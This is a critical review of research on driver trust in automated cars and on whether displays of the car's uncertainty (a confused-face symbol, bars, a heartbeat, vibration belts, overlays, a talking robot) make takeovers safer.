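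0.95 × 5.5 + 0.05 × 2 ≈ 5.3 at 95% accuracy,

and by the same sum 4.8 at 80% and about 4.5 at 70%. Average trust would follow accuracy even if nobody had learned anything about the car from one video to the next.

The failure rates were also far higher than a carmaker could accept. People can notice the difference between one failure in 20 and six in 20, but real failures should be much rarer. If a car fails in one hazard out of 1,000, a driver who encounters 20 hazards has a 98% chance of seeing no failures. If it fails in one out of 10,000, the chance is 99.8%. The driver would notice almost no difference between the two cars, although one fails ten times as often.

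The researchers measured behaviour by pausing each video for nine seconds before the car responded to the hazard. They asked participants whether they would like to take over, and then, once they had seen what the car did, whether they wanted to change their answer. Accuracy had no significant effect on either measure, but the starting condition did. People who had begun with ten successes gave first answers that more often matched what the car turned out to need. People who had begun with ten failures changed their answers more often. (The paper's abstract has this last result the wrong way round.)

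So people's ratings of the car depended mostly on the video they had just watched, while their decisions still reflected the first ten. This suggests that a driver who starts out overtrusting a car may keep leaving it in control even after she begins to rate it lower. The evidence is fairly weak, though. Clicking an answer carries no risk, and the car coped in most of the 20 videos, so people's decisions could match its performance more often just because they offered to take over less. Fog and snow also appeared in the failure videos but in only three of the successful scenarios, so participants could have used the weather to predict failures, which has little to do with trust.

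Some driving studies that Ayoub and colleagues review also suggest that early experience matters. In one, people who got no takeover requests in their first drive did not lower their trust after getting some in the second. In another, the first takeover request reduced trust strongly, but trust then rose between the first and the eighth. The cause of a problem also seems to matter to drivers, since trust fell more after errors inside the car, such as a sensor fault, than after problems with outside causes, such as a roadblock.

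### Drivers who do nothing

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a person does the work of a machine that doesn't exist yet or isn't available to researchers. For *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) fitted a Ford with a second set of controls in the back, so an experimenter could steer it as if it were driving itself. The participants, aged 30 to 75, spent about two hours on public roads switching between manual driving, partial automation and conditional automation. On a test track, they then followed another car at about 72 km/h in the conditional mode. When the two cars neared a cardboard box in the lane, one braked and the other swerved, so the participant suddenly saw the box while their own car was already avoiding it.

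Of the 34 drivers with usable video, 11 reached for the steering wheel, but only 2 of them took control. Most of the 34 had seen what was happening, since 22 were looking at the road ahead just before the manoeuvre. Britten and colleagues conclude that after a couple of hours on public roads, most participants trusted the system enough not to intervene.

However, the researchers never asked the drivers about trust, and there are other possible explanations for the inaction. They had told participants that a person in the back had a second set of controls and could take over in a dangerous situation, so participants may have trusted that person rather than the automation. Participants were also on a test track, where they might reasonably have assumed that nobody would let them crash, and their instructions said they didn't need to watch the road or keep their hands on the wheel in this mode.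 The manoeuvre was also fairly gentle, at about 0.3 g, which is well within what a car can do.

Lack of time is a less likely explanation for why the other drivers didn't intervene. The manoeuvres lasted 5 to 8 seconds, and the two drivers who intervened braked 2.3 and 3.0 seconds after the manoeuvre began. But some of the others may still have been working out what was happening by the time the car had dealt with it.

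In simulators, drivers have intervened more often. Britten and colleagues cite one study in which between 16% and 26% of drivers took over when the car braked for a vehicle cutting in, and another in which more than half took over when the car was bringing itself to a safe state. The first group had far less distance to the hazard, so the difference may come from how frightening the situation was rather than how much people trusted the car.

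Even if the drivers on the test track trusted the automation, their inaction can't show whether they trusted it too much. The car was avoiding the box correctly, so drivers with calibrated trust had no reason to intervene, and drivers who would have let the car hit the box would also have done nothing. Studies of partial automation have found that some drivers do let the car hit an object, even with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. To tell the two kinds of driver apart, an experimenter has to include cases in which the car fails to avoid the object.

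### Does trust predict monitoring and takeover time?

If drivers who trust a car more also watch the road less, a cabin camera could help estimate their trust. Several studies have found this link. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* (2021), drivers with low trust scanned the areas relevant to driving more often, while those with high trust spent longer watching videos. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) also reports that people monitor less as their trust rises, although studies that tried to infer trust from the pattern of eye movements, rather than from where and for how long people looked, had inconsistent results. Ebinger and colleagues list other driving studies that found no correlation between trust and monitoring.

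For *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 drivers in a Level 3 simulator and asked each driver once, at the end, how much they trusted the system. While the car was driving itself, drivers who trusted it more looked at a tablet for longer and were slower to look at the central mirror. But trust had no significant relation to how much they looked at the road and its surroundings.

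Cai and colleagues interpret looks at the tablet as a shift towards secondary tasks, but these drivers had no secondary task. The tablet was the car's display, showing the speed limit, upcoming events and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so drivers who looked at it for longer may have been monitoring the automation more closely. The researchers also tested 78 relations between trust and gaze and found eight that were significant. About four would appear significant by chance if trust had no effect.

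Britten and colleagues cite two studies in which drivers with higher trust took longer to resume control, and one in which drivers with lower trust were more likely to take over by themselves in critical situations. But Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, found that people with very little time to decide tended to make the cautious choice, such as avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested. Drivers may therefore act the same way in an emergency whether or not they trust the car.

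Some of the disagreement may come from mixing two questions. The first is whether a driver watches the road more when her own trust falls. The evidence that she does is reasonably good. In the high-risk drive, for example, people's trust and their attention to the video both dropped. The second is whether people who rate their trust in the car at 6 watch the road less than people who rate it at 4. This should be harder to detect, because people use rating scales differently and also differ in how much they like the video or how obliged they feel to watch the road.

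### Predicting trust with a model

Computational models try to deal with these differences by describing each driver's trust with equations. Many earlier models either averaged reliance over people or periods of time, or needed a lot of data to estimate probabilities. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, propose a model with 12 parameters that they can fit to a single driver. It updates her trust *T* every second:

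*T*(next) = *a* × *T*(now) + *b* × *d* + *c*

Here *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, *b* is the effect of the construction zone, *a* is how strongly trust carries over from one second to the next, and *c* is any steady drift. Perceived risk and mental workload each have an equation of the same form. Each driver has a personal threshold for trust, perceived risk and workload. The model predicts that she will use the automation if her trust or workload is above its threshold, or if her perceived risk is below its threshold.

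For example, if a driver has *a* = 0.98, *b* = −0.006 and *c* = 0.014, her trust on an ordinary road settles at 0.014 / (1 − 0.98) = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a construction zone it moves towards (0.014 − 0.006) / 0.02 = 0.4. The remaining gap shrinks by 2% per second, so her trust takes about 34 seconds to fall halfway, to 0.55. If 0.55 is her threshold, and neither her risk nor her workload gives her a reason to keep the automation on, she switches it off at about that point. With *a* = 0.9 and the same two resting levels, she would switch it off after about 7 seconds.

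These thresholds help in interpreting trust ratings, since one driver with a rating of 0.6 could be about to switch the automation off while another with the same rating is far from doing so. A car with access to both the rating and the threshold could, for example, send an earlier takeover request to a driver whose trust is far above her threshold, because people who trust a car too much tend to take over badly.

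Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to 16 people, aged 19 to 31, who drove through a simulated city with construction zones and rated their trust, workload and the risk of an accident at junctions. For nine of them, the model matched all three ratings to within an average error of 0.1. For 13 drivers, its predictions of whether the automation was on were right more than 80% of the time. This result is less impressive than it sounds because, for three of the 13, the model was right at least 90% of the time just by predicting that the driver would never change anything.

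In a harder test, the researchers fitted the model to the first half of a drive and used it to predict the second half, for the seven drivers it had described well. It predicted reliance with over 80% accuracy for four of them, including one whose three takeovers it predicted after about five minutes of data. For two others it was right about 41% and 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin.

The model also leaves out much of the feedback loop. The automation never failed in this experiment, so the model describes how trust responds to difficult roads but not to mistakes by the car. It also assumes that trust changes in the same way whether the automation is on or off, although a driver who has switched it off can no longer see how well it drives. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to relax this assumption. They also hope to replace the ratings with eye tracking and heart rate, since drivers on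 real roads can't give a rating at every red light. Trust estimates based on these measures could be poor for drivers whose gaze is only weakly related to their trust.

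## Does showing drivers the car's uncertainty make takeovers safer?

In the few simulator experiments that have tested this, showing drivers the car's uncertainty usually made takeovers safer. When the car failed, drivers who could see how uncertain it was kept further from a collision, or took over sooner, than drivers who couldn't. It's less clear whether the displays helped because of the information they carried or only because they made people look up from what they were doing.

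A driver who never looks up from her video has no reason to trust the car less. An uncertainty display could give her one by showing signs of trouble before the car makes a mistake.

### A confused face and seven bars

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested the simplest kind of display, a symbol that is either on or off. The symbol, a cartoon face with a confused look and open palms, appeared in the instrument cluster in unclear situations. Participants used a highly automated car in a simulator while doing other tasks, and had to cooperate with the automation to drive safely. One group had the symbol and the other had no information about uncertainty. Everyone drove with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation.

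When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision than drivers without it. They also had better situation awareness and understood better that the car could fail. Even so, they rated their trust in the car higher and were more willing to accept it.

Part of the analysis used quantile regression, which estimates an effect at several points of a distribution instead of only at the mean. This suits the problem because a display that improved the average takeover but left the most dangerous ones unchanged would prevent few crashes.

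In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested a display with more levels. Their 59 Swedish drivers travelled through simulated snow in a self-driving car, and one group saw seven bars that filled up as the car's confidence rose. *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020) compares the bars to the signal strength display on a mobile phone.

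*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports that drivers with the bars took over faster, and could also look away from the road and do other tasks for longer. Looking away more should slow a driver's response. It would explain both results if these drivers looked away when the bars were full and looked back when the bars emptied.

However, Krüger and colleagues classify the simulated car as Level 2, which means the driver must keep watching the road. A display that lets her look away for longer encourages her to neglect that job. She also becomes more dependent on the display, and if the car failed while all seven bars were full, she could be worse off than without it.

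### A heartbeat in the fog

Kunze and colleagues ran the experiment with the most detailed results. They showed the car's uncertainty on the instrument cluster as a stylised heartbeat, with its rate in beats per minute. They chose a heartbeat because people's hearts speed up under stress, so drivers should find a racing pulse easy to interpret. The rate depended only on visibility. It was 50 when drivers could see about 1,000 metres and rose by 30 at each of three steps down to 91 metres, where it reached 140. Whenever the rate rose, the screen also turned red for half a second.

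The 34 drivers, half of whom had the display, first practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres. They then spent 20 minutes in a Level 3 car on a simulated British motorway. The car kept to 70 mph (113 km/h) while the driver did a visual search task on a tablet, deciding whether a target was present among distractors. Near the end, the fog reached its thickest, and 40 seconds later the car issued a takeover request. The car was then 7 seconds from hitting a stopped vehicle, and another vehicle was passing on the right.

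| Average result | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Takeover time* | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Correct answers about the traffic | 68% | 49% |

*Difference not statistically significant.

Drivers with the display stayed further from a collision and steered less abruptly. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because each group had only 17 people. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in minimum time to collision, calculated from the reported test statistics, runs from 0.1 to 2.1 seconds, so the display could have made almost no difference or a very large one.

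Halfway through the drive, the experimenters froze the simulator and asked four questions about the traffic, which they had set up to match the later emergency but without the stopped vehicle. Drivers with the display did better on all four questions. The significance test treated the 136 answers as independent, although they came from only 34 people. A driver who was watching the road when the simulator froze probably got several answers right, so this evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.037 suggests.

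Most of the display group's advantage seems to have come from what drivers did after their first input, rather than from reacting faster. At a constant speed, a driver who makes the same lane change 0.27 seconds later gets 0.27 seconds closer to the obstacle. The groups' minimum times to collision differed by 1.12 seconds, so the 0.27-second difference in takeover time could explain only about a quarter of that.

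The fog may help to explain this. At 113 km/h, the car covers about 220 metres in 7 seconds, so with 91 metres of visibility the stopped vehicle was still out of sight when the request came. A driver without the display who looked up from the tablet would have seen fog and a passing car, but no obvious reason for the request. A driver with the display had 40 seconds' notice that the car was having difficulty, so she was more likely to have been watching the road and to know about the car on her right.

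It's hard to tell whether the display affected takeover time. Kunze and colleagues suggest that both groups reacted equally quickly because the search task kept them alert. The experiment was also too small to settle the question. If takeover times have a standard deviation of one second, an experiment with 17 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about a second or more. Krüger and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this experiment as one in which uncertainty information led to faster takeovers.

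### What the display cost drivers

Drivers with the heartbeat display took over better, but they also did more work. In the fitted model, they glanced at the road, instruments or display about 10 more times a minute than the other group in clear conditions, when they could see for a kilometre, and about 23 more times a minute in thick fog. Many of those glances were useful, because the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points in the fog. But they spent 12% of their time before the takeover request looking at the display, when they could have been watching the road or doing the search task.

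Drivers with the display also solved fewer search problems than the other group at every level of visibility. They rated their effort at 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.7 without the display. They particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues conclude that the display increased workload, although the other five workload ratings, including mental demand and frustration, didn't differ significantly. The display had no measurable effect on the drivers' own heart rates, so it probably didn't make them much more anxious.

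These drawbacks are hard to reconcile with the seven-bar experiment, in which drivers with the display could give more attention to other tasks. Perhaps a row of bars is easier to read than a pulse, or perhaps the difference comes from the search task, which Kunze and colleagues told everyone to do. Drivers without the display had little reason to interrupt that task, so any extra monitoring by drivers with the display would reduce the number of problems they solved compared with the other group.

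The extra effort also makes it doubtful that drivers would keep checking such a display for months. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving*, argues that drivers who are busy with something else probably miss changes on displays they have to look at directly. Later experiments therefore tested vibration and lights at the edge of vision.

### Why average trust is the wrong test

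The symbol raised drivers' trust ratings, while the heartbeat lowered them in thick fog and did not significantly raise them in clear conditions. Kunze and colleagues had expected higher trust when uncertainty was low, because of the earlier result and because people tend to trust machines with human features more. They suggest that a pulse isn't human enough to raise trust, and that only an easily recognised feature such as a face does. The earlier symbol was a face, which is consistent with this explanation, but the two experiments differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish it.

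There may be no conflict to explain. Take again an aid that is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in snow, and suppose a driver trusts it at 85% in all weathers. She then gets a perfect uncertainty display, and her trust becomes 95% in clear weather and 60% in snow. If it snows for 20% of the drive, her average trust is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%,

which is 3 points higher than before. If it snows for half the drive, her average is

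0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%,

which is 7.5 points lower. The driver and the display are the same in both cases, and her trust matches the aid perfectly in both. All that changed is how much snow the experimenter put in. The starting point matters too, because a nervous driver who had trusted the aid at only 70% would have a higher average with the display on either drive.

If a display raised average trust in one experiment and another display lowered it in a second, either display could have improved or worsened calibration. For example, a reassuring face that raised trust by 10 points in all weather would raise the average, but drivers who already trusted the car too much in snow would trust it even more.

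A better test is whether trust changes when the car's ability changes. Kunze and colleagues asked drivers several times during the drive to rate, as a percentage, how much they currently trusted the car to drive safely. In the display group, the fitted ratings fell by about 16 percentage points with each step towards thick fog, or nearly 50 points over the full range. Without the display, they fell by less than one point per step, which was not statistically significant.

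In Lee and See's terms, this is good evidence that the display improved resolution, since drivers distinguished between levels of capability that the other group treated alike. It is weaker evidence of calibration. To judge whether a 50-point drop was the right size, the researchers would need to know how likely the car was to fail at each level of fog, but they based the pulse on visibility alone, and the car drove through most of the fog without trouble.

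The ratings may also exaggerate the effect. Drivers saw a number that rose and fell with the car's uncertainty, and when an experimenter asked them for a rating, some may have based it on that number without feeling very differently about the car. The gaze and search-task results are harder to explain this way. Drivers with the display solved about 3.6 fewer search problems per minute with each step towards thick fog, so their behaviour changed as well as their ratings.

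Drivers without the display saw the same fog through the windscreen, but their trust stayed about the same. The drivers studied by Ebinger and colleagues did trust their car much less in heavy rain, though the swerves and the money at stake could also have lowered their trust. Bad weather alone may not lower trust if the car seems to be handling it. A swerve is evidence that the car is having trouble, and an uncertainty display can give drivers that evidence before the car swerves or even if it never does.

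### Did drivers need the information or just a reason to look up?

The red flash alone may have made drivers look up from their tablets, and in thick fog they could then see for themselves that conditions were bad. They might have responded just as well to a flash with no heartbeat, or to a message asking them to watch the road.

Kunze and colleagues included the flash deliberately. They argue that even a driver with well-calibrated trust can miss a failure, because when the car is reliable she has good reason to spend most of her time on other things. They therefore think a system should draw her attention in critical situations as well as inform her. This is a reasonable design argument, and a carmaker may not care which part of the display makes takeovers safer. But it matters for the theory that showing uncertainty helps. It also matters for drivers, who don't need to spend an eighth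 of their time looking at a pulse if a simple alert works as well.

The gradual changes in behaviour suggest that the display was more than an alarm. Kunze and colleagues point out that drivers behaved differently at low, intermediate and high uncertainty, whereas a plain alert would presumably have made them look up in much the same way each time. They take this as a reason to show several levels of uncertainty. But drivers who look up can also see how thick the fog is, so a series of plain alerts might have produced some of the same pattern.

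Two other differences between the groups could have contributed. The display group received an explanation of the display before the drive, which may have taught them that fog is a problem for the car's sensors. Both groups heard that automated cars can fail, but the group without the display had nothing to connect this with fog. The display group also got a 40-second early warning before the takeover request, while the other group got only the request, 7 seconds before a collision. An earlier alert with no information about uncertainty might have had a similar effect, since drivers respond faster when they can anticipate a request.

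Hopkins's master's thesis, *Human Automation Coordination* (2019), comes closer to a fair comparison. In a simulator, she compared a continuous display of the automation's reliability with a simple takeover request 6 seconds before the failure, and with no display. Both the display and the request improved takeovers. When outside cues suggested that a failure might be coming, drivers appeared to take over sooner and better with the reliability display than with the request.

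This suggests that an uncertainty display can do more than a late alert. But it doesn't separate the effect of the information from the effect of its timing, because the reading on a continuous display can start to fall long before the last 6 seconds. The advantage also appeared when there was something outside to see, which is when making people look up should help.

To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could give one group the full display and another the same flashes at the same moments, without the pulse or the number. Both groups would need to be told the same things about how fog affects sensors. A third group could have a display that changes just as often but is unrelated to the car's actual uncertainty. If all three groups drove equally well, the uncertainty information would be contributing very little to their performance.

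### Would it work on a real road?

The pulse in the fog experiment always followed visibility exactly, and the only failure came when the pulse was at its maximum, so drivers never had a reason to doubt it. A real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and the estimate would sometimes be wrong.

Drivers could learn to ignore even a correct display, because high uncertainty doesn't mean that a failure is likely. Suppose a car's display reaches its highest level 50 times a year, and the car needs an emergency takeover on one in every 1,000 of those occasions. That risk could be many times higher than usual, so the warning is justified. But a driver would see 250 of these warnings in five years, and the chance that she never has to take over is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. By then she may well have stopped paying attention to the display. Kunze and colleagues recognise this danger, which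 researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each driver had a failure within 20 minutes, soon after practising several emergencies. They acknowledge that failures are rarer in real use. They chose a single failure because earlier experiments with repeated takeovers were even less realistic, and because they couldn't wait for a natural failure in a laboratory. They add that people become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer.

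That last point could count for or against the display. If drivers without a display become very inattentive in a car that almost never fails, they have more to gain from a timely warning than the alert participants in a simulator did. But drivers may also become inattentive to the display. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much effort the display takes to check and how often it changes for no visible reason.

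Another limitation is that all of Kunze and colleagues' participants drove the same route with the same sequence of fog. The fog thickened towards the end so that the most critical moment came when drivers were likely to be most complacent. Because both groups had the same sequence, tiredness alone can't explain why one did better. The researchers varied only the fog, to keep the cause of any effect clear, and they note that poor lane markings, traffic or other weather might affect drivers differently.

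Fog is a rather special case because it limits the driver's view as well as the car's. When the pulse reached 140, a driver could check the warning by looking outside, and the poor visibility already gave her reason to be careful. With a misaligned radar on a sunny day, she couldn't see the problem by looking outside, so the display could be more valuable than it was in the fog. But she might also be less inclined to believe it, because the road would look clear.

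No replications of the three main experiments appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. All three compared drivers who saw an uncertainty display with drivers who had no information about uncertainty, and the most detailed recorded only one emergency per person. A larger experiment could use the same heartbeat display with a clear road and a faulty sensor, and include drives in which the pulse rises but no emergency follows.

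## Which ways of showing uncertainty work, and what do they cost the driver?

No way of showing uncertainty has clearly worked better than the others. Vibration has helped drivers in fog, and people can put colours in order more easily than other visual codes. But several of the studies that compare designs used still images or videos, so nobody had to take over the driving. Most designs also had drawbacks, usually extra effort or distraction, and some displays raised people's opinion of the car even though its driving hadn't improved.

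### On the dashboard, on the road or at the edge of vision

The confused face, the seven bars and the heartbeat all appeared in the instrument cluster, so drivers had to keep glancing down at them or risk missing a change.

A car can instead project the signal onto the windscreen so that it seems to lie on the road. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, designed one overlay for the car's uncertainty about steering and another for its uncertainty about speed. They showed 46 participants still images of a driving scene to find out which visual codes people read most easily. Each participant saw three levels of each of 11 codes, including colour, size, transparency and rate of flashing, and put the three levels in order.

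A score of 1 means that everyone chose the same order, and random sorting would give about 0.5. Colour, running from blue through purple to red, scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed. Some other codes did little better than chance, such as the position of the overlay for steering (0.57) and the coarseness of its pattern for speed (0.52). Participants also rated colour the most suitable code, giving it 83 out of 100 for steering and 79 for speed, while no other code got more than 69.

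However, participants sorted the images by urgency rather than uncertainty. The researchers chose the more familiar word because people in pilot tests had struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability. But urgency and uncertainty can call for opposite designs. A blurred outline on a map suggests doubtful data, while participants tended to put sharp outlines at the urgent end. If a designer blurred an overlay as the car became less certain, drivers might think the situation was getting less urgent.

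Participants also saw all three levels side by side, whereas a driver would see only one at a time and might not recognise purple as the middle level. Kunze and colleagues add that colours may mean different things in other cultures and that some codes may be hard to see in daylight.

An overlay on the road helps only a driver who is looking at the road. That suits Level 2, where the driver should be watching the road anyway, but a Level 3 driver watching a video could miss the overlay completely. A signal at the edge of vision might reach both drivers. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier design that combined a strip of lights with a vibrating seat so that people could keep their eyes on the road.

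### Adding sound and vibration

In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of signal together. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 drove a simulated Level 2 car once a week for three weeks. The researchers compared the first and last drives, each half an hour long. In both, the car reached its limits four times: in a sharp bend, in a traffic jam, in fog, and where the road markings had worn away.

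One group had a basic display that showed only which systems were on. The other group also saw a cloud in the instrument cluster. The cloud was yellow when the car was nearing its limits, and larger and red when the car was about to reach them. A message gave the reason and the action to take, such as slowing to 85 km/h for a sharp bend. When the car stopped steering, these drivers heard a short series of falling notes and felt three jerks in the steering wheel.

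The extra signals improved driving only in fog. When the car handed back control in fog, drivers with the extra signals then averaged about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the other group. The signals made no significant difference to lane position in bends or on worn markings, or to the gap to the car in front in traffic jams. Practice seems to have mattered more on worn markings, where the average distance from the centre for both groups combined fell from 1.42 metres in the first drive to 1.07 in the last.

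Drivers with the extra signals looked at the cluster more than the other group before bends and worn markings, but not before fog. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that in fog drivers noticed the cloud's size and colour in their peripheral vision, while in the other two situations they were reading the message. If so, a simple signal at the edge of vision would be better for driving than text. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the cloud from that of the notes and jerks, which drivers could also notice without looking. Drivers got notes and jerks in bends too, and their driving there was no better, which gives some support to the researchers' explanation.

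The extra signals also took more effort. Drivers who had them rated their workload at 21.6 out of 60, compared with 16.2 in the other group. Workload fell with practice in both groups, but the gap between them didn't shrink significantly. Monsaingeon and colleagues argue that some extra effort may be useful, because people pay less attention when a task is too easy. This is plausible for someone supervising a Level 2 car, but the benefit should then show up in their driving, and it did in only one of four situations.

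Trust rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale in the group with the extra signals, while the median change in the other group was zero. Some of this increase could be justified, since a car that warns of its limits should be easier to use safely. But the automation was equally capable in both groups, and drivers with the extra signals mostly coped no better when it stopped.

### A vibration that shows where the danger might be

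Touch can also indicate direction. In the master's thesis *Feeling Uncertain*, Driessen (2019) used this to convey uncertainty about where other vehicles were. Driessen gave 14 people a belt with 16 small vibrating motors and asked them to drive at 120 km/h in a simulator, in fog that limited visibility to 33 metres. Participants drove manually throughout, so the experiment didn't test takeovers.

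The belt vibrated on the side from which a vehicle was approaching, and more strongly as the time to collision fell. In a tunnel, the simulated sensors could measure the distance to a far-off vehicle but could not identify its lane. One version of the belt did not vibrate until the vehicle came within 33 metres. Another swept a vibration back and forth across the directions in which the vehicle might be.

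The most useful comparison involves slower vehicles ahead. They travelled at 80 km/h, so a driver at 120 km/h closed the gap at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. A belt that first signalled at 33 metres therefore gave about 3 seconds' warning (33 / 11.1 ≈ 3), while the other two versions gave 9 seconds.

| Signal about a slower vehicle ahead, in fog | Time to collision at first signal | Average minimum time to collision |
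|---|---|---|
| No signal until the lane is known | about 3 s | 1.24 s |
| Sweeping vibration while the lane is unknown | 9 s | 2.59 s |
| Exact direction from the start | 9 s | 3.90 s |

The sweeping vibration more than doubled the safety margin, but much of this could come from the 6 extra seconds of warning. A plain buzz with the same timing might have worked as well. Still, a vague early signal helped drivers more than an exact late one, which is a reason not to hold back a warning until the sensors are sure. Comparing the sweeping signal with an exact one that started at the same time better measures what drivers lost by not knowing the lane. With the sweeping signal, they came about 1.3 seconds closer to a collision and rated their workload higher.

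How much people valued the sweeping signal depended on what they could see for themselves. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated its usefulness at 1.37 in the foggy tunnel but only 0.16 in rain, when the driver could see the traffic clearly even though the sensors were uncertain. Switching the belt off when the driver can see well would be one solution, but Driessen points out that the driver then couldn't tell whether a still belt meant that no vehicle was coming or that the system had withheld an unneeded warning.

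Participants' comments suggest two more problems. One person couldn't tell whether the belt was meant to convey uncertainty or was just impossible to interpret. Another said they would like to have such a belt but would probably be tempted to drive faster with it, which could reduce some of the safety benefit.

### One overall level or more detail?

A single level of uncertainty can warn a driver that the car is in difficulty, but it doesn't show what the difficulty is. Giving the level as a number doesn't solve this and may create other problems. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people in cars easily misread percentages. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which both bars and percentages lowered trust and made people take longer to interact with the system than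 they did without a display.

Showing separate uncertainty levels for steering and speed would help drivers judge how far to trust each function, which Lee and See call specificity. Kunze and colleagues cite evidence that distrust of one unreliable aid can spread to others that work well, and separate levels might prevent this. A driver on a road with worn markings could then take over the steering and leave the speed to the car. But participants in the sorting study each judged only one of the two functions and never drove, so the study couldn't test whether separate levels have this effect.

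In the Level 2 car, extra signals did not significantly improve drivers' understanding of when speed control stopped. In bends and on worn markings, the car stopped steering but continued to control its speed. Drivers with the extra signals heard two notes when only the steering stopped and three when both functions stopped, and the instrument cluster highlighted the affected functions. Yet after the last drive, the groups with and without these signals both averaged only 5 to 6 out of 10 on whether speed control stopped in these situations. The researchers suggest that drivers may not have noticed the distinction.

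The signals did help drivers learn that the car had limits. Drivers with the extra signals scored 6.2 out of 10 when asked whether the car could handle any bend, compared with 4.3 in the other group. They also knew more about its limits in traffic jams. But bends and traffic jams were two of the situations in which their driving was no better, so knowing that a car may fail in a bend evidently doesn't ensure that a driver will steer well when it does.

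### Doubt about particular road users

A display can also show which vehicles or pedestrians the car is unsure about. Colley and colleagues tested this in two online studies, using coloured lines on the road to show where the car expected each vehicle to go. In the first study, 280 people each watched one of 13 versions of a two-minute video of a simulated city ride. One version had no lines, and the other 12 had lines that differed in shape, colour and transparency. Coloured lines ran from blue near the vehicle, where the prediction was most certain, to red at the far end.

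None of the 12 versions differed significantly from the video without lines in trust, mental workload, perceived safety or overall situation awareness. The results don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that colour conveys uncertainty best, and Colley and colleagues write in the body of the paper that there was "no clear best visualization". They chose coloured lines for the second study partly because the sorting study had favoured colour, and they left out transparency because people understood transparent lines less well.

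The first study was also a poor test of whether people can use information about uncertainty. The simulated car predicted every path correctly, and viewers couldn't use the colours to tell a predictable vehicle from an unpredictable one because every coloured line went from blue to red.

For the second study, the researchers used nearly seven minutes of footage from real roads and predictions from real software. Each of the 238 participants saw either no lines, the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, or both. Trust averaged 3.71 out of 5 among people who saw the car's path and 3.41 among those who didn't. This difference was significant, but trust didn't differ significantly in a test across all four groups, so the evidence is fairly weak. According to the abstract, showing the paths of other vehicles also improved perceived safety, but that result wasn't significant.

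The lines had a clearer effect on how people rated the driving. Those who saw only the predicted paths of other vehicles rated the car's steering 6.03 out of 7, compared with 5.14 among people who saw no lines. Everyone had watched the same filmed drive, with a person driving the car, so the lines made the steering seem better without changing it. A carmaker could therefore use a display like this to make customers more confident in a car, whether or not it drove well enough to justify that confidence.

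The display also left out much of the uncertainty. The software predicted six possible paths for each vehicle, but the researchers drew only the most probable one to avoid clutter. Suppose the software gives a van a 55% chance of staying in its lane and a 45% chance of pulling out. The driver would see only the path for staying in its lane, even though she needs to be ready for both.

Jansen and colleagues instead let people see the software's mistakes. Over three days, 50 participants watched six eight-minute videos of drives through the German city of Ulm. The software coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and signs yellow, and icons above pedestrians showed its prediction of whether they would cross. The display showed no confidence level, so viewers had to judge the software's reliability from its errors, which included flickering icons and a statue marked as a person.

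Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. But everyone saw the display, so the rise may have come just from watching several drives in which nothing went wrong. It's unclear whether the extra trust was justified, since the software was still making mistakes on the last day.

Twenty-five participants, half of the total, wrote comments about the videos. Ten described errors that undermined their trust, and nine complained about distracting colours or flashing, including one who reported headaches. Participants liked the vehicle markings best, and some suggested removing the icons that predicted what pedestrians would do. Removing them would make the display more pleasant but would also hide one of the least reliable parts of the software.

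None of these video studies tested takeovers. Jansen and colleagues assumed a car at Level 4 or 5, where passengers never have to intervene. People watching a video closely are also likely to notice details that a driver busy with something else would miss. Designers can use their ratings to reject a confusing or irritating display, but not to show that a display makes a handover safer.

### Explaining the problem in words

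Speech can give the driver a warning and the reason for it without her having to look at anything. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested a small talking robot with 30 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. On the first drive, the robot told them what was happening and why, all at once. On the second, it told them only what was happening, and they could ask for more information up to twice. Everything it told half the drivers was accurate, but about a third of what it told the other half was wrong.

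Drivers found the on-demand robot more natural to talk to and thought it responded faster. However, everyone had the full explanations first, so that they would know what they could ask for later. Some of the difference may therefore come from practice.

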